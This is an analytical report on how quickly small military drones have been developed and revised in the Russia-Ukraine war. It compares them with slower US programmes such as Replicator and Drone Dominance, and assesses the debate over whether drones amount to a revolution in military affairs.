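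That is quicker than any of the well-dated hardware responses in Ukraine, most of which took between six months and a year. But the gunners needed those eleven weeks only to deploy the fuse and the radar and learn to use them. Britain and the United States had begun work on both around 1940, several years earlier. The two days Starlink took to arrive in Ukraine are also misleading because they leave out development time.

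### How the weapons compare

The times below run from the start of development, or from the main contract if the start is unclear, to first use by troops or initial capability. Costs are rough, and some include development or supporting equipment.

| Weapon or system | Time to field | Revision interval | Unit cost | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | About a year or less | Days for code, about six months for hardware | $300–400 | Mixed, mostly from makers and armies |
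| Russian glide-bomb kit | Under a year | About eight months | About $20,000 | Good for dates, weak for range |
| Flamingo cruise missile | About nine months to successful tests | Unknown | About $500,000 | Weak, mostly the maker's claims |
| Starlink in Ukraine | Days, using an existing network | About a day for one software fix, years for satellites | A few hundred dollars per terminal | Good for delivery, one official's account of the fix |
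| Cyber operations | Days to many months | Days | No meaningful figure | Patchy, since attackers hide their work |
| Maven targeting software | About eight months | Not published | No meaningful figure | Good for dates, weak for accuracy |
| F-35 fighter | Nearly 14 years | Years for major upgrades | $80–100 million | Strong |
| Dark Eagle hypersonic missile | About seven years | About a year for software | About $40 million per missile | Strong for delays, cost is an estimate |
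| Sentinel ballistic missile | Over ten years, planned | Not yet in service | About $200 million, with silos and control centres | Strong for delays, weak for future dates |
| New Patriot radar | Six to eight years | Software updates, interval not published | Over $100 million | Strong |
| MQ-25 tanker drone | About ten years or more, planned | Not yet in service | Nearly $220 million, with development | Strong for delays |
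| Triton surveillance drone | About 15 years | About seven weeks for software | Over $100 million | Strong |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Five to six years, planned | Not yet in service | $25–30 million, planned | Fair |
| V-1 flying bomb, 1942–44 | Two years | Not comparable | About 5,000 Reichsmarks | Strong for dates |

Small drones are one of several military technologies that are developing quickly. Glide-bomb kits and targeting software take about as long to field. Starlink's software and cyber operations are probably revised faster than drones, and glide-bomb hardware is revised only slightly slower. FPV drones are the only weapon in the table that combines fast revision with a price of a few hundred dollars and production in the millions.

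Differences in the evidence also exaggerate the gap. Auditors look for and publish delays in American programmes, while most figures for the fast weapons come from companies and armies that want to look quick. Nobody publishes an equivalent list of failed Ukrainian drone projects, and there must be many. Better records would probably narrow the difference between drones and the big American programmes, but they could hardly eliminate a gap between one year and twelve.

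## Why do small drones change quickly, and can peacetime militaries match them?

Glide-bomb kits and targeting software also develop quickly, so the causes are unlikely to be unique to drones. Some of the usual explanations are that small drones use commercial parts, open-source software and modules that a workshop can swap, and that a failed one costs little. Others are specific to Ukraine, where soldiers deal directly with manufacturers, procurement rules reward results, and the country is fighting to survive. Because Ukraine has all of these conditions, its experience alone can't show which matter most. Armies with only some of them make a better comparison. The United States, which has not been invaded, has spent more than three years trying to copy Ukraine's speed.

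### Parts, software and cheap failures

Builders of FPV drones had little to invent because drone racers and film crews had already created a market for small motors, cameras and flight controllers (the circuit boards that keep a drone steady). Chinese factories supplied these parts cheaply. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, has said that a drone can go from start to prototype in 18 months and that no start-up could do the same with an F-35, according to Defense One's *Ukraine’s milestone shows drones prevent defeat, but don’t secure victory*.

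Ukrainian programmers had a similar head start because they could build on working open-source software, which anyone can read and change. The two firmware packages that restored Ukraine's jammed radio links in 2024 are adapted from ExpressLRS and Betaflight, which hobbyists use for radio control and flight control. The programmers added encryption and frequency changes. But Schwennesen and colleagues report that Russia has recovered the Ukrainian firmware and is working hard to adapt it.

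A small drone's radio, camera, motors and frame are separate modules, so a workshop can replace one without redesigning the others. Sometimes a new part makes room for another. One Ukrainian workshop installs electronics in the hollow core of a fibre-optic spool, and Russian technicians pack extra explosive there. Swapping parts makes more work for crews, who have to configure each new combination and often ask for help in private chat groups or from AI chatbots.

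Failed experiments with small drones are also cheap. A company could crash 1,000 FPV drones for about $400,000, roughly 1% of the price of one Dark Eagle hypersonic missile, so a drone workshop can learn by trial and error. The US Air Force plans only five test flights for its smaller hypersonic missile, so its engineers have to get most things right beforehand.

### Direct orders from the front

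In some Ukrainian units, the people who fly drones also modify them. Schwennesen and colleagues visited an assembly workshop run by an elite strike unit and met what they call "fighting technicians", who turn complaints from the front into design changes. Many links between units and civilian engineers are informal, often through family. Elite units that welcome foreign researchers are probably better connected than most, so an ordinary brigade may wait longer for a fix.

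Russia could buy the same Chinese parts, but its procurement officials were slow to accept a home-grown encrypted radio link. The Rubicon Centre, which deals directly with manufacturers, had much more success. Rubicon also had plenty of money and its pick of recruits, but the difference suggests that access to parts is not enough.

Ukraine's government has made it easier for companies to enter the market. Chatham House's *What Ukraine can teach Europe and the world about innovation* (2025) credits it with reducing bureaucracy, offering tax incentives and setting up Brave1, an agency that connects start-ups with military units. The government has also let units choose their own equipment. On DOT-Chain Defence, a state-run online marketplace, a unit with a budget picks from nearly 800 items made by more than 200 Ukrainian companies. The state procurement agency then signs the contract, pays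 and arranges delivery, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Nearly half a million UAVs and other equipment delivered to the military*.

Units can also spend their e-points at a second marketplace, Brave1 Market. The points cannot be used elsewhere, as Petrov explains in *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement*. *How DOT-Chain Defence is changing rules of game for Ukraine’s drone industry* reports that units earn 40 points for destroying a tank and 6 for an infantryman. It also reports that troops used to wait months for new supplies. Units have ordered more than 500,000 drones with points, according to *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence.

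Average delivery now takes nine days through DOT-Chain and seven through Brave1 Market. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Troops have placed $1 billion in orders in the first year* reports that the Brave1 average covers items in stock. Neither figure measures how long a company takes to design something new. The marketplaces probably speed up revision, since a manufacturer whose drone stops working can lose orders within weeks. But they can't explain why drones changed quickly early on, because both opened in 2025, after FPV drones had spread along the front and the new firmware had restored their radio links. Before then, charities and brigades did much of the buying.

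### The pressure of survival

The political scientist Stephen Peter Rosen argued in 1988 that armies make their major innovations mostly in peacetime, over decades, when senior officers can protect new ideas and promote the people behind them. In war, he thought, armies are too rushed and disorganised to do much more than adapt. Colonel Mykyta Zhuiko of the Ukrainian army disagrees in *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He points out that after about two years of full-scale war, Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones, which changed the military's organisation and doctrine as well as its equipment. In his view, the threat to the country's existence made officials less tolerant of delay, and combat quickly showed which ideas worked.

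Zhuiko's example is a good one, but volunteers had laid some of the groundwork before 2022 by starting the Delta battlefield map and collecting commercial quadcopters for the army. Ukraine had been fighting in the east since 2014, yet its procurement reforms had little effect until 2023. Commercial parts were available throughout, so the full-scale invasion seems to have made a large difference.

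Other wars suggest that danger alone isn't enough to make armed groups improve their drones quickly. Resistance groups in Myanmar, with commercial parts and local workshops, revised their drones repeatedly without any state marketplace. Sudan's army was also fighting for survival but made few changes to its imported drones. The most likely explanation is that the pressure of war helps little unless an army already has cheap parts and people who can modify them. Procurement reform matters more for spreading a good design than for inventing it.

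### Chinese parts and uneven quality

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that 95% of the drones Ukraine buys for its forces are Ukrainian-made (*95% of drones procured for the Defence Forces are Ukrainian-made*, 2026). The figure covers finished drones rather than their parts. Schwennesen and colleagues cite an industry assessment from December 2025 that put local production at about 85% for frames and casings but only 25% for flight controllers, motors and thermal cameras. Ukraine still imported most of its digital video links. Chinese companies dominate the supply of controllers, motors and the magnets inside them, and China has tightened its export restrictions.

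Shortages also affect quality. Around 2024, drone crews reported high failure rates in 3D-printed parts. Workshops had made these parts because they couldn't reliably buy the originals. Supplies have since improved. Loose procurement also carries a risk of corruption. Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau has accused officials and National Guard members of inflating the prices of drones and jammers in return for kickbacks of up to 30% of the contract.

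### State-led and civilian-led innovation

American drone development has mostly run from the top down. The state identifies a need, sets detailed requirements and pays contractors to meet them over many years. This approach produced the Predator, which suited wars in which the United States controlled the sky and wanted to find and kill particular people. It also produced the Aquila, a small Army reconnaissance drone of the 1980s. Contractors developed its data link and sensors at the same time and then struggled to fit them into one airframe. In operational tests the Aquila met its requirements on only 7 of 105 flights, and the Army gave up on it.

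In Ukraine, volunteers and small companies tried many designs, soldiers tested them in combat, and the state later paid for large numbers of those that worked. This required large donations from private groups and citizens, which Defense One puts at $2.5 billion since 2024. The approach also left the army with a confusing mix of drones and units that are hard to coordinate.

State-led development should do better when a country expects a short, intense campaign that depends on a few sophisticated weapons, and when it has time to test them. Its strict procurement rules also make corruption harder. Civilian-led development should do better in a long war of attrition, where the army loses equipment constantly and the enemy keeps adapting. This approach needs a large pool of civilian engineers and a government willing to tolerate some chaos.

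The comparison suggests the hypothesis that civilian-led innovation can sometimes beat state-led innovation, but this is so modest that it would be hard to disprove. A more useful hypothesis is that every new weapon loses its advantage as the enemy adapts, so an army's lasting advantage depends less on the weapon's sophistication than on how quickly and cheaply the army can revise it and how junior a person can approve the change. The American and Ukrainian cases can't settle this, because they are only two cases and they differ in the enemy, the decade and the kind of aircraft. A proper test would compare hit rates before and after many countermeasures in several armies.

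Peacetime armies can also adopt a new way of fighting too eagerly. Kendrick Kuo of the US Naval War College argues that Britain did this with tanks before the Second World War. The British army expected tanks to fight with little help from infantry and artillery, and German forces that combined all three destroyed British armoured brigades in North Africa.

### Replicator

Replicator, announced in August 2023, was the Pentagon's first large attempt to match Ukraine's drone numbers. The Pentagon planned to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems by August 2025, mainly to offset China's advantage in numbers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). It sought about $1 billion for the programme over three budget years. In August 2024, the Department of Defense's *DOD Innovation Fact Sheet* (2024) described the programme as on track to deliver "multiple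 thousands".

By the deadline it had delivered hundreds. T.S. Allen, who had run the first part of the programme until that summer, said that thousands more were on contract and "still rolling off the assembly line", as DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) reported. The programme may therefore have been late rather than a complete failure. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the drones were any good, because the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) is classified. ("Department of War" is a second name that the Pentagon adopted in September 2025.)

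Defense One (2026) attributes the slow progress partly to the lack of a permanent organisational home and steady funding. If so, the Pentagon has been slow to settle on a remedy. In late 2025 it moved Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group within Special Operations Command (The Washington Times, 2025). In July 2026 it put all its uncrewed programmes under a single manager (Seapower, *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, 2026). On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth unveiled an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026), which should start work in late 2027 (Trevithick, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*, 2026).

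Money is no longer the main shortage, at least in the budget request. The Pentagon asked for nearly $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in 2027, up from $225.9 million in 2026. An official told Task & Purpose that the 2027 figure combines all spending on uncrewed systems, including training and maintenance, so much of the apparent 240-fold increase isn't new spending.

The new manager's office has delivered more than Replicator did. In November 2026 it reported sending over 25,000 systems, costing about $782 million, to US Central Command, which covers the Middle East. But Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) shows that more than 24,000 were defences against drones. Only about 1,300 were one-way attack drones, fewer than Ukraine launched at long range in an average week in March 2026. Iranian drones had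 hit American facilities in the Gulf that spring, so the emphasis on defence makes sense, but this was not really peacetime procurement.

The United States can move fast when it copies a finished design. Its first squadron of one-way attack drones deployed to the Middle East in December 2025 with the LUCAS, a cheap American copy of the Shahed. Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) describes a LUCAS taking off from a Navy ship.

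### Drone Dominance

The Pentagon's main effort on small drones is Drone Dominance, a roughly $1 billion programme launched in December 2025. Companies compete in rounds called "Gauntlets", military operators fly and score the drones, and the best companies get the largest orders. The original plan was to buy about 340,000 drones over two years, with the price falling from $5,000 to $2,300 each, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*.

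The goals soon became easier. Testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) gave a target of over 200,000 drones by January 2028, about 40% fewer than first planned. By June the Department of War was aiming for about $3,000 per drone.

The first round took place in February and March 2026. A British company, Skycutter, came first with a fibre-optic drone developed with the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall. The two companies had redesigned the drone without Chinese parts, which American law bars the military from using. A Skycutter representative said in Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026) that SkyFall makes 123,000 drones a month. At that rate, SkyFall would need about a week to build the 30,000 drones the Pentagon wanted from the whole first round.

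The Pentagon's suppliers have taken much longer. In March 2026 an official promised the 30,000 drones would reach units within five months, according to DefenseScoop (2026). In June the Department of War said it had ordered all 30,000, but Breaking Defense found only 20,000 on the programme's website. By 25 August the website listed 22,320 ordered and 13,440 delivered, or 45% of the 30,000 promised. Some of the delivered drones were still awaiting inspection. Only 3 of the 11 companies had delivered their full orders.

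Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026) attributes the delays to a shortage of permitted motors, batteries, chips and sensors. This explanation seems likely because the companies had money and working designs. The shortage is also some of the best evidence that cheap Chinese parts are an important cause of Ukraine's speed. Skycutter's redesign shows that engineers can replace the Chinese parts, but producing the substitutes in bulk is harder.

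The second round, in August 2026, led to planned purchases of about 60,000 drones. The largest order, for 14,000, went to the Californian company Neros, whose winning model has terminal guidance. Terrill (2026) reports in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* that Neros has won roughly $100 million in orders. If that sum also covers the 4,400 drones ordered from Neros in the first round, the average is about $5,400 each. Officials say that the second-round drones are cheaper, and the sum may include spare parts or training, but there is little evidence yet of a price near $3,000. Ukraine pays $300 to $400 for a basic FPV drone.

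### Germany and China

German procurement has had delays too. Germany ordered its first Skyranger vehicles, which carry a gun for shooting down drones, from Rheinmetall in early 2024. Two years later, German media reported that the programme was at least 16 months late. A Ukrainian manufacturer blames certification. In a public reply to Rheinmetall's chief executive, cited by Schwennesen and colleagues, he said that European companies need at least three years and hundreds of millions of euros to get even a small upgrade approved. He is a competitor, so his account may be biased. The delay is also only weak evidence about how fast Germany could build small drones, because an armoured vehicle with a radar and a gun is far more complicated than an FPV drone.

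China has the opposite problem from the United States. Its factories make the drone parts that other countries need, but its army hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so it gets no combat feedback of its own. Trade publications reported in late 2024 that Poly Technologies, a state-owned arms company, had an order for nearly a million one-way attack drones for delivery by 2026. No official count of deliveries seems to be public.

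| Programme | Promise | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Thousands of systems by August 2025 | Hundreds by then |
| Drone Dominance, first round | 30,000 drones by about August 2026 | 13,440 by 25 August |
| Drone Dominance, all rounds | About 340,000 drones in two years, later over 200,000 by January 2028 | About 60,000 more planned after the second round; final round due in 2027 |
| German Skyranger | First vehicles ordered in 2024 | At least 16 months late |
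| Chinese one-way attack drones | Nearly a million by 2026, according to trade publications | No public count |

### Do stockpiled drones go out of date?

If the Pentagon does buy 200,000 small drones, they would last about 22 days at Ukraine's rate of use of 9,000 a day, and some might be obsolete by the time they were needed. An American war might use far fewer, especially in the Pacific, where a drone with a range of 15 kilometres would often have no targets within reach.

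New models are improving. In the first Gauntlet, only 24% of drones flew 10 kilometres. About six months later, all 11 models in the long-distance test reached 15 kilometres, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. The comparison probably exaggerates the progress, because the second round had a separate long-range contest and companies entered drones suited to it. Still, an army that bought a large stock of drones in March would have had reason to wish it had waited until September.

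Jamming can make a weapon obsolete even if nothing better is available. Ukrainian troops at Kramatorsk told Schwennesen and colleagues that the American Switchblade, a small one-way attack drone, was "not up to the job". Replicator had selected one version, the Switchblade 600, though the soldiers may have meant an earlier one. The soldiers had similar complaints about satellite-guided shells and rockets, so jamming could also make stocks of other guided weapons obsolete.

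Some parts of a drone become obsolete faster than others. A frame, motor or explosive charge can stay useful for years, whereas a new jammer can make a radio useless within months. Modular designs therefore make stockpiling less risky. In a hypothetical case, an army stores 100,000 drones that cost $3,000 each, or $300 million in all. If the enemy learns to jam their radios and each radio is a $150 module, the army can replace all the radios for $15 million plus labour. If the radio is built into the main circuit board, the army may have to replace much of the drone.

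Software updates are cheaper still, but they only work if the hardware can support them. New code can make a radio change frequency more often, but it can't add frequencies that the chip and antenna don't cover. Programmers also need to know what the enemy is doing. French and German firms get some of that information through joint ventures with Ukrainian companies, while the United States has largely stayed out of such ventures. American export rules are another obstacle. Schwennesen and colleagues describe a case in which it took weeks of specialist work to find out which department regulated a plastic loading device for shotguns.

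Frequent small orders spread the risk. An army that wants 40,000 drones in stock and retires each one after two years could buy all 40,000 at once every two years, or 10,000 every six months. Both plans cost the same if the price doesn't change, but with smaller orders at least a quarter of the stock is always less than six months old, and the factory never has to close. Drone Dominance works somewhat like this, with rounds about six months apart. Its managers also want winning companies to revise their drones with test units every week or month, which would be closer to Ukrainian practice.

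Standby factories would let an army buy most of its drones after a war begins, when it knows more about the enemy's jammers. But an idle factory still needs trained workers and a supply of parts. The first Drone Dominance companies together delivered fewer than 3,000 drones a month, while Ukraine uses roughly 270,000, and a shortage of parts seems to have limited production more than assembly did. The US Army is therefore trying to make components itself through a project called SkyFoundry, and the Pentagon has lent $800 million to Performance Drone Works, an Alabama company, to mass-produce parts. Standby assembly lines might be short of parts until those factories are running.

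One advantage of a stored drone over one in daily use is that the enemy has had no chance to capture it or practise jamming it. A design kept secret until a war begins might work unusually well for a few weeks, and the army would need those weeks to get the next version into production.

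## Has rapid change made drones decisive?

Armies fund rapid drone updates because they expect them to help win wars, but a temporary lead is of little use unless an army can exploit it before the enemy adapts. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) reports that when Ukraine's Hornet drones began attacking supply trucks in spring 2026, a Russian military blogger thought Russia was unlikely to adapt within six to twelve months. Six months later, the front line had hardly moved. If Ukraine wanted to stop the Russian army, which had been gaining ground since late 2023, this was a very good result, though it was a poor one if Ukraine wanted to gain territory.

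### What would count as a revolution

Much of the argument is about whether drones amount to a "revolution in military affairs", or RMA. Soviet theorists developed an early version of the idea in the 1970s and 1980s. They expected networks of sensors and precision weapons to give the first army to have them an advantage of more than ten to one. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment then widened the idea beyond technology. *What Military Revolution?*, Greenwood's article for the Marine Corps Association, gives the usual formula of new technology combined with new ways of fighting and changes in how armies are organised.

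Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister in 2019–20, declares a revolution in his Carnegie paper, *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026). He uses nearly the same formula but adds a test of results. In a real revolution, established ways of fighting stop working, and armies that stick to them become "decisively noncompetitive". Railways and the telegraph fail this test, in his view, because they changed logistics and command but left battlefield doctrine largely intact.

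Neither definition includes speed of revision. Greenwood cites Andrew Marshall, who ran the Office of Net Assessment for four decades, for the view that a change's importance depends on its kind and how much it improves an army, whatever its pace.

It would be good evidence of a revolution if competent troops failed when they used the old methods, in more than one war. Victory is a poor test, because most lists of revolutions in military affairs include Germany's combination of tanks, radios and aircraft in 1940, and Germany lost the war.

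Hoffman, Ekici and Ruth (2026) argue in *Does the Evolution of Drone Warfare in Ukraine Constitute a Revolution* that drones are a "military revolution", a rare kind of change that reshapes whole states and societies. One well-known list has only five since the 17th century, including the French Revolution and nuclear weapons. Hoffman and colleagues apply four criteria from the Pentagon strategist Andrew Krepinevich: technological change, the linking of systems, new ways of operating and new organisation. Drones probably meet all four. But the criteria don't measure what armies achieve, so an army could meet every one of them and gain nothing.

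### Cheap precision in large numbers

For decades an army could buy many inaccurate weapons or a few accurate ones. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that commercial electronics and software had largely removed this trade-off. He called the result "precise mass". Zagorodnyuk's case centres on "affordable precise mass", in which he includes Russia's glide bombs. The revolution he describes is therefore in cheap, accurate weapons generally, of which drones are the most common kind.

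He also argues that control of the air has split into layers. An air force can drive enemy jets from the sky and still not stop drones that fly a hundred metres above the ground. Western armies have long assumed that their ground troops can gather and move once they control the air, and much of their doctrine would no longer be valid if that assumption is wrong.

The ground war offers strong evidence of drones' effect. The Institute for the Study of War reports that neither army has been able to mass infantry or heavy equipment within 30 kilometres of the front in the numbers needed for a breakthrough. Since 2025, Russian attacks have mostly consisted of one to three soldiers trying to slip past Ukrainian positions. Russia took Pokrovsk this way while its drones cut the city's supply routes, but the campaign lasted 22 months and led to no further breakthrough.

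Zagorodnyuk concedes that the change is at an early stage and that fully autonomous weapons often disappoint. He also thinks drones currently favour the defender, whereas earlier revolutions mostly favoured the attacker. He has an obvious interest in persuading Western armies to learn from Ukraine, and some of his evidence is shaky. He repeats the claim that drones cause over 80% of casualties. He also writes that NATO intercepted the 19 Russian drones that entered Poland in September 2025, and spent far more than the drones cost. Meduza's *The weapons of tomorrow* reports that 15 to 17 of about 20 came down only when they ran out of fuel. That weakens his cost comparison and makes NATO's defences look worse.

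### The front line in 2026

The best evidence that drones can affect a whole campaign comes from 2026. By the institute's count, Russia gained an average of 13.2 square kilometres a day in 2025, about 0.8% of Ukraine over the year. In the first four months of 2026 it gained an average of 2.9 a day, 70% less than in the same months of 2025. The figure up to 21 May was 4.6 a day if areas that Russian soldiers had infiltrated but did not control are included.

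The institute credits several causes. Ukraine's new corps headquarters planned better, and the Delta battlefield map became compulsory for all Ukrainian units in August 2025. Ukraine attacked Russian air defences for months and, according to a Ukrainian official, had 1.3 strike drones for every Russian one. It also hunted the crews of Russia's Rubicon Centre, and the institute believes this had greatly weakened Rubicon by early 2026. If so, Ukraine had at least partly countered Rubicon's attacks. Russia's loss of Starlink on 1 February also helped, but it can't have started the Ukrainian counterattacks in the south, which had begun by 29 January.

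Those counterattacks also complicate the idea that drones have made armour obsolete. A Russian blogger claimed that Ukraine first sent 300 to 400 drones into one small area at once. Ukrainian armoured vehicles then got 19 kilometres behind previously observed Russian positions, which the institute thinks would have been impossible a year earlier. Drones had helped to make armoured advances possible again, at least locally. Neither army could yet manage operational manoeuvre, which means moving large enough forces far enough to decide a campaign.

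Since then the trackers have often disagreed about which side was gaining ground:

| Month in 2026 | Institute for the Study of War | Other count |
|---|---|---|
| April | Russia lost 116 km² | Russia gained 141 km² |
| October | Russia lost 27 km² | |
| November | Russia gained just under 20 km² | Ukraine regained 88 km² |

The other count for April is from the Ukrainian group DeepState, reported by The Kyiv Independent, and the one for November is from Костенко (2026), in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*. The institute's later figures come from RFE/RL's Ukrainian service and from Smart and Pfarrer (2026), in *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*. Positions in the front zone are so intermixed that it is often unclear who holds a given field. Every count is far below the 400 square kilometres a month that Russia averaged in 2025, which indicates that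 its advance had nearly stopped.

Ukraine's General Staff estimated that 68,104 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded in November. In *Les pertes de l'armée russe ont doublé en un an*, Saillofest (2026) found that Russian losses had doubled in a year and that, from January 2025, months with higher losses tended to bring Russia less ground. This fits the view that drones have increased attackers' losses and made attacks less useful, but the correlation doesn't show how much of the effect came from drones rather than mines, artillery or better Ukrainian planning.

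Drones are also most likely to affect the outcome of the war by causing casualties. Russian losses have reportedly exceeded recruitment since December 2025. In early 2026 Russia was signing up about 940 contract soldiers a day, according to a Ukrainian government project, and needed at least 1,100 to meet its annual target. The institute argues that President Putin's plan for victory depends on sustaining a slow advance indefinitely. If drones help end that advance, they will have had a strategic effect even without a Ukrainian breakthrough.

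There was reason in May to doubt this would last. Meduza (2026) reported a Ukrainian corps' warning that a major Russian offensive had begun between Pokrovsk and Dobropillia, where Russia had the advantage in both infantry and drones. *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* (Cole, 2026) reported that Russia had made only marginal advances at Dobropillia by November. *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026) judged it "very likely" that the autumn offensive in the Donbas had run out of strength. But Ukraine gained no ground in the last week of November either.

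### Fuel, supplies and the Kerch bridge

Drones have also done damage far behind the front. A Ukrainian drone operator told The Kyiv Independent that Russia had moved its depots from 60–80 kilometres behind the line to 100–120 kilometres or more. He is not a neutral source, but Russian officials have acted as if the threat were real. On 21 May the Russian-installed governor of Kherson region restricted civilian lorries on the main road to Crimea.

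The effect on Russia's economy is harder to judge. Reuters calculated that strikes on oil facilities cut Russian output by 300,000 to 400,000 barrels a day in April. Russia still earned more from oil than a year earlier, because the war in Iran had raised prices and the United States had temporarily waived some sanctions.

Ukraine's pause in attacks on Russian refineries from 15 to 30 October provides a rough experiment. Hill (2026), in *Ukraine Update*, reports that fuel production recovered during the pause and then fell at its fastest rate of the year. Hill is a commentator who wants Ukraine to win, but this timing is better evidence than a yearly total because it makes other explanations less likely. However, with imports of 400,000 barrels a day, Russia was still meeting most of its fuel demand at the end of November.

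In November Ukraine also brought down a road span of the Kerch bridge to Crimea. According to Hill, it first spent weeks destroying radars, jammers and air defences, then attacked over two nights with waves of drones and Neptune, Flamingo and other missiles. Three earlier attempts had caused only temporary damage. It is unknown how much the drones contributed to the success. Trains still cross the parallel rail bridge, but more slowly.

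### The case against

Mandle's *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems* is dated 2026, but its newest evidence is from December 2024 and Mandle predicts peace talks for 2025, so it is best read as a view of the war in early 2025. Mandle argues that drones bring tactical novelty without strategic results, and that large numbers of them can't make up for a shortage of soldiers. Mandle also expected Russia to outlast Ukraine and keep the land it had claimed. Nearly two years later, the war continues and Russia has almost stopped advancing. The point about manpower has held up better, since Ukraine is still short of infantry.

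Greenwood argues that neither side has broken through and that each quickly copies or counters what the other invents. He cites RUSI's finding that 60–80% of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets in 2024, and the analyst Amos Fox's objection that drones can't take territory, hold ground, seal borders or protect populations. But a defender doesn't need a breakthrough, because a weapon that stops the enemy from moving can save a country from defeat. Fox's objection still applies to Ukraine's larger aim of recovering occupied land, which troops would have to enter and hold.

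According to Greenwood's history, the United States used about as many laser-guided weapons over North Vietnam in 1972 as in the Gulf War of 1991, but with far less effect, because the weapons took nearly two decades to mature. If drones mature at a similar pace, four years without a decisive result is only weak evidence that they won't become decisive.

The best-known academic case against a drone revolution is *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022). It describes air warfare as a contest between hiders and finders, in which an aircraft must avoid detection while looking for targets that are also hiding. The paper tests this idea on the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and concludes that drones do not produce revolutionary effects by themselves. Air defences can shoot them down, ground troops can hide from them, and they need expensive support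 and trained crews.

Ukraine's experience with the Bayraktar TB2 supports the argument in *Military drones, air defence, and the hider-finder competition in air warfare* (Calcara, Zaccagnini and colleagues, 2023). The TB2 destroyed tanks, guns and ships in the first weeks of the invasion, but became much less useful once Russian air defences improved. However, the paper is explicitly about aircraft like the TB2 and the Reaper. A $400 FPV drone doesn't need to survive, and its crew can hide several kilometres away. The paper's reasoning about hiding still applies to small drones, but its reasoning about cost and vulnerability mostly doesn't.

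Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, makes a broader case for continuity. In *Military Power* (2004) he argued that since 1918 armies have survived modern firepower by spreading out, using cover and combining their weapons well. He thinks an army's skill at this matters more than its technology. In 2023 he applied the argument to Ukraine, pointing out that tank losses there were not unusual by the standards of the world wars. Britain won the Battle of Amiens in 1918 despite losing nearly all its tanks in four days.

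Biddle was writing before Russia or Ukraine had millions of FPV drones. Soldiers in Ukraine now spread out as thinly as they can, and drones still find them, sometimes inside buildings. He could answer that armies have been spreading out for a century and that this continues the trend. The test is whether a skilled army can still advance by combining its weapons. Ukraine's 19-kilometre armoured attack suggests that it can, but only after hundreds of drones had cleared the way, so both sides of the debate can cite it.

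### Are drones a substitute for other weapons?

Sceptics also argue that drones dominate in Ukraine because both armies lack better options. An expert interviewed by Hoffman and colleagues traces the FPV drone to Russia's advantage in artillery, which he puts at four to one or more. Ukrainian soldiers, looking for any way to hit back, began strapping grenades to their small scouting drones. According to Meduza, Ukraine had fewer than 30 relatively modern Western aircraft in October 2025. It also lacks soldiers, and *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a front line increasingly held by machines.

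Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at RUSI, concludes that NATO doesn't need millions of small drones. Its aircraft would destroy Russia's air defences, then attack Russian forces with bombs whose guidance kits cost $20,000 to $30,000 each, less than one Geran drone. Bronk accepts that American pilots have never faced air defences on Russia's scale, and European air forces would probably struggle to destroy them without American help.

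Zagorodnyuk agrees that shortages pushed Ukraine towards drones but denies that this settles their value, since an improvised substitute can turn out better than the original. The best test is Russia, which had more guns, aircraft and soldiers than Ukraine and still chose to build millions of drones. That is hard to explain if drones are only a poor army's replacement for artillery. The test is imperfect, however, because Russian jets couldn't safely fly over Ukrainian positions and Russia also ran short of shells.

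Iran's attacks on Gulf bases in 2026 are better evidence against relying on air power, because Shaheds got through to American facilities despite the huge American advantage in the air. The attacks support Zagorodnyuk's claim about layers of airspace, but because they targeted fixed sites, they are little evidence of whether an American armoured division could still advance.

The sceptics' best argument may be Meduza's observation that fast-moving warfare in Ukraine had ended by late 2022, when there were still relatively few drones. Something else must have caused the deadlock, probably a mixture of mines, artillery, trenches and reserves that arrived in time. Drones may have prolonged it and made it deadlier.

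### Which earlier claims have held up

Events have been hard on both sides of the debate.

| Earlier claim | How it looked by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Medium-sized drones like the TB2 will transform war (2020–22) | Wrong where air defences work |
| Drones are too costly and vulnerable to transform war (2022) | Still sound for large drones, weak for small ones |
| FPV drones destroy only 10–15% of vehicles (Mandle, on 2024 evidence) | Probably out of date; Ifri put the share of losses to all drones at 60–70% by 2025 |
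| Drones have given neither side a decisive edge (CNAS, 2024) | Still true of the war as a whole, less so of the front in 2026 |
| Russia will outlast Ukraine and win a settlement in 2025 (Mandle) | Wrong about 2025, still open after that |

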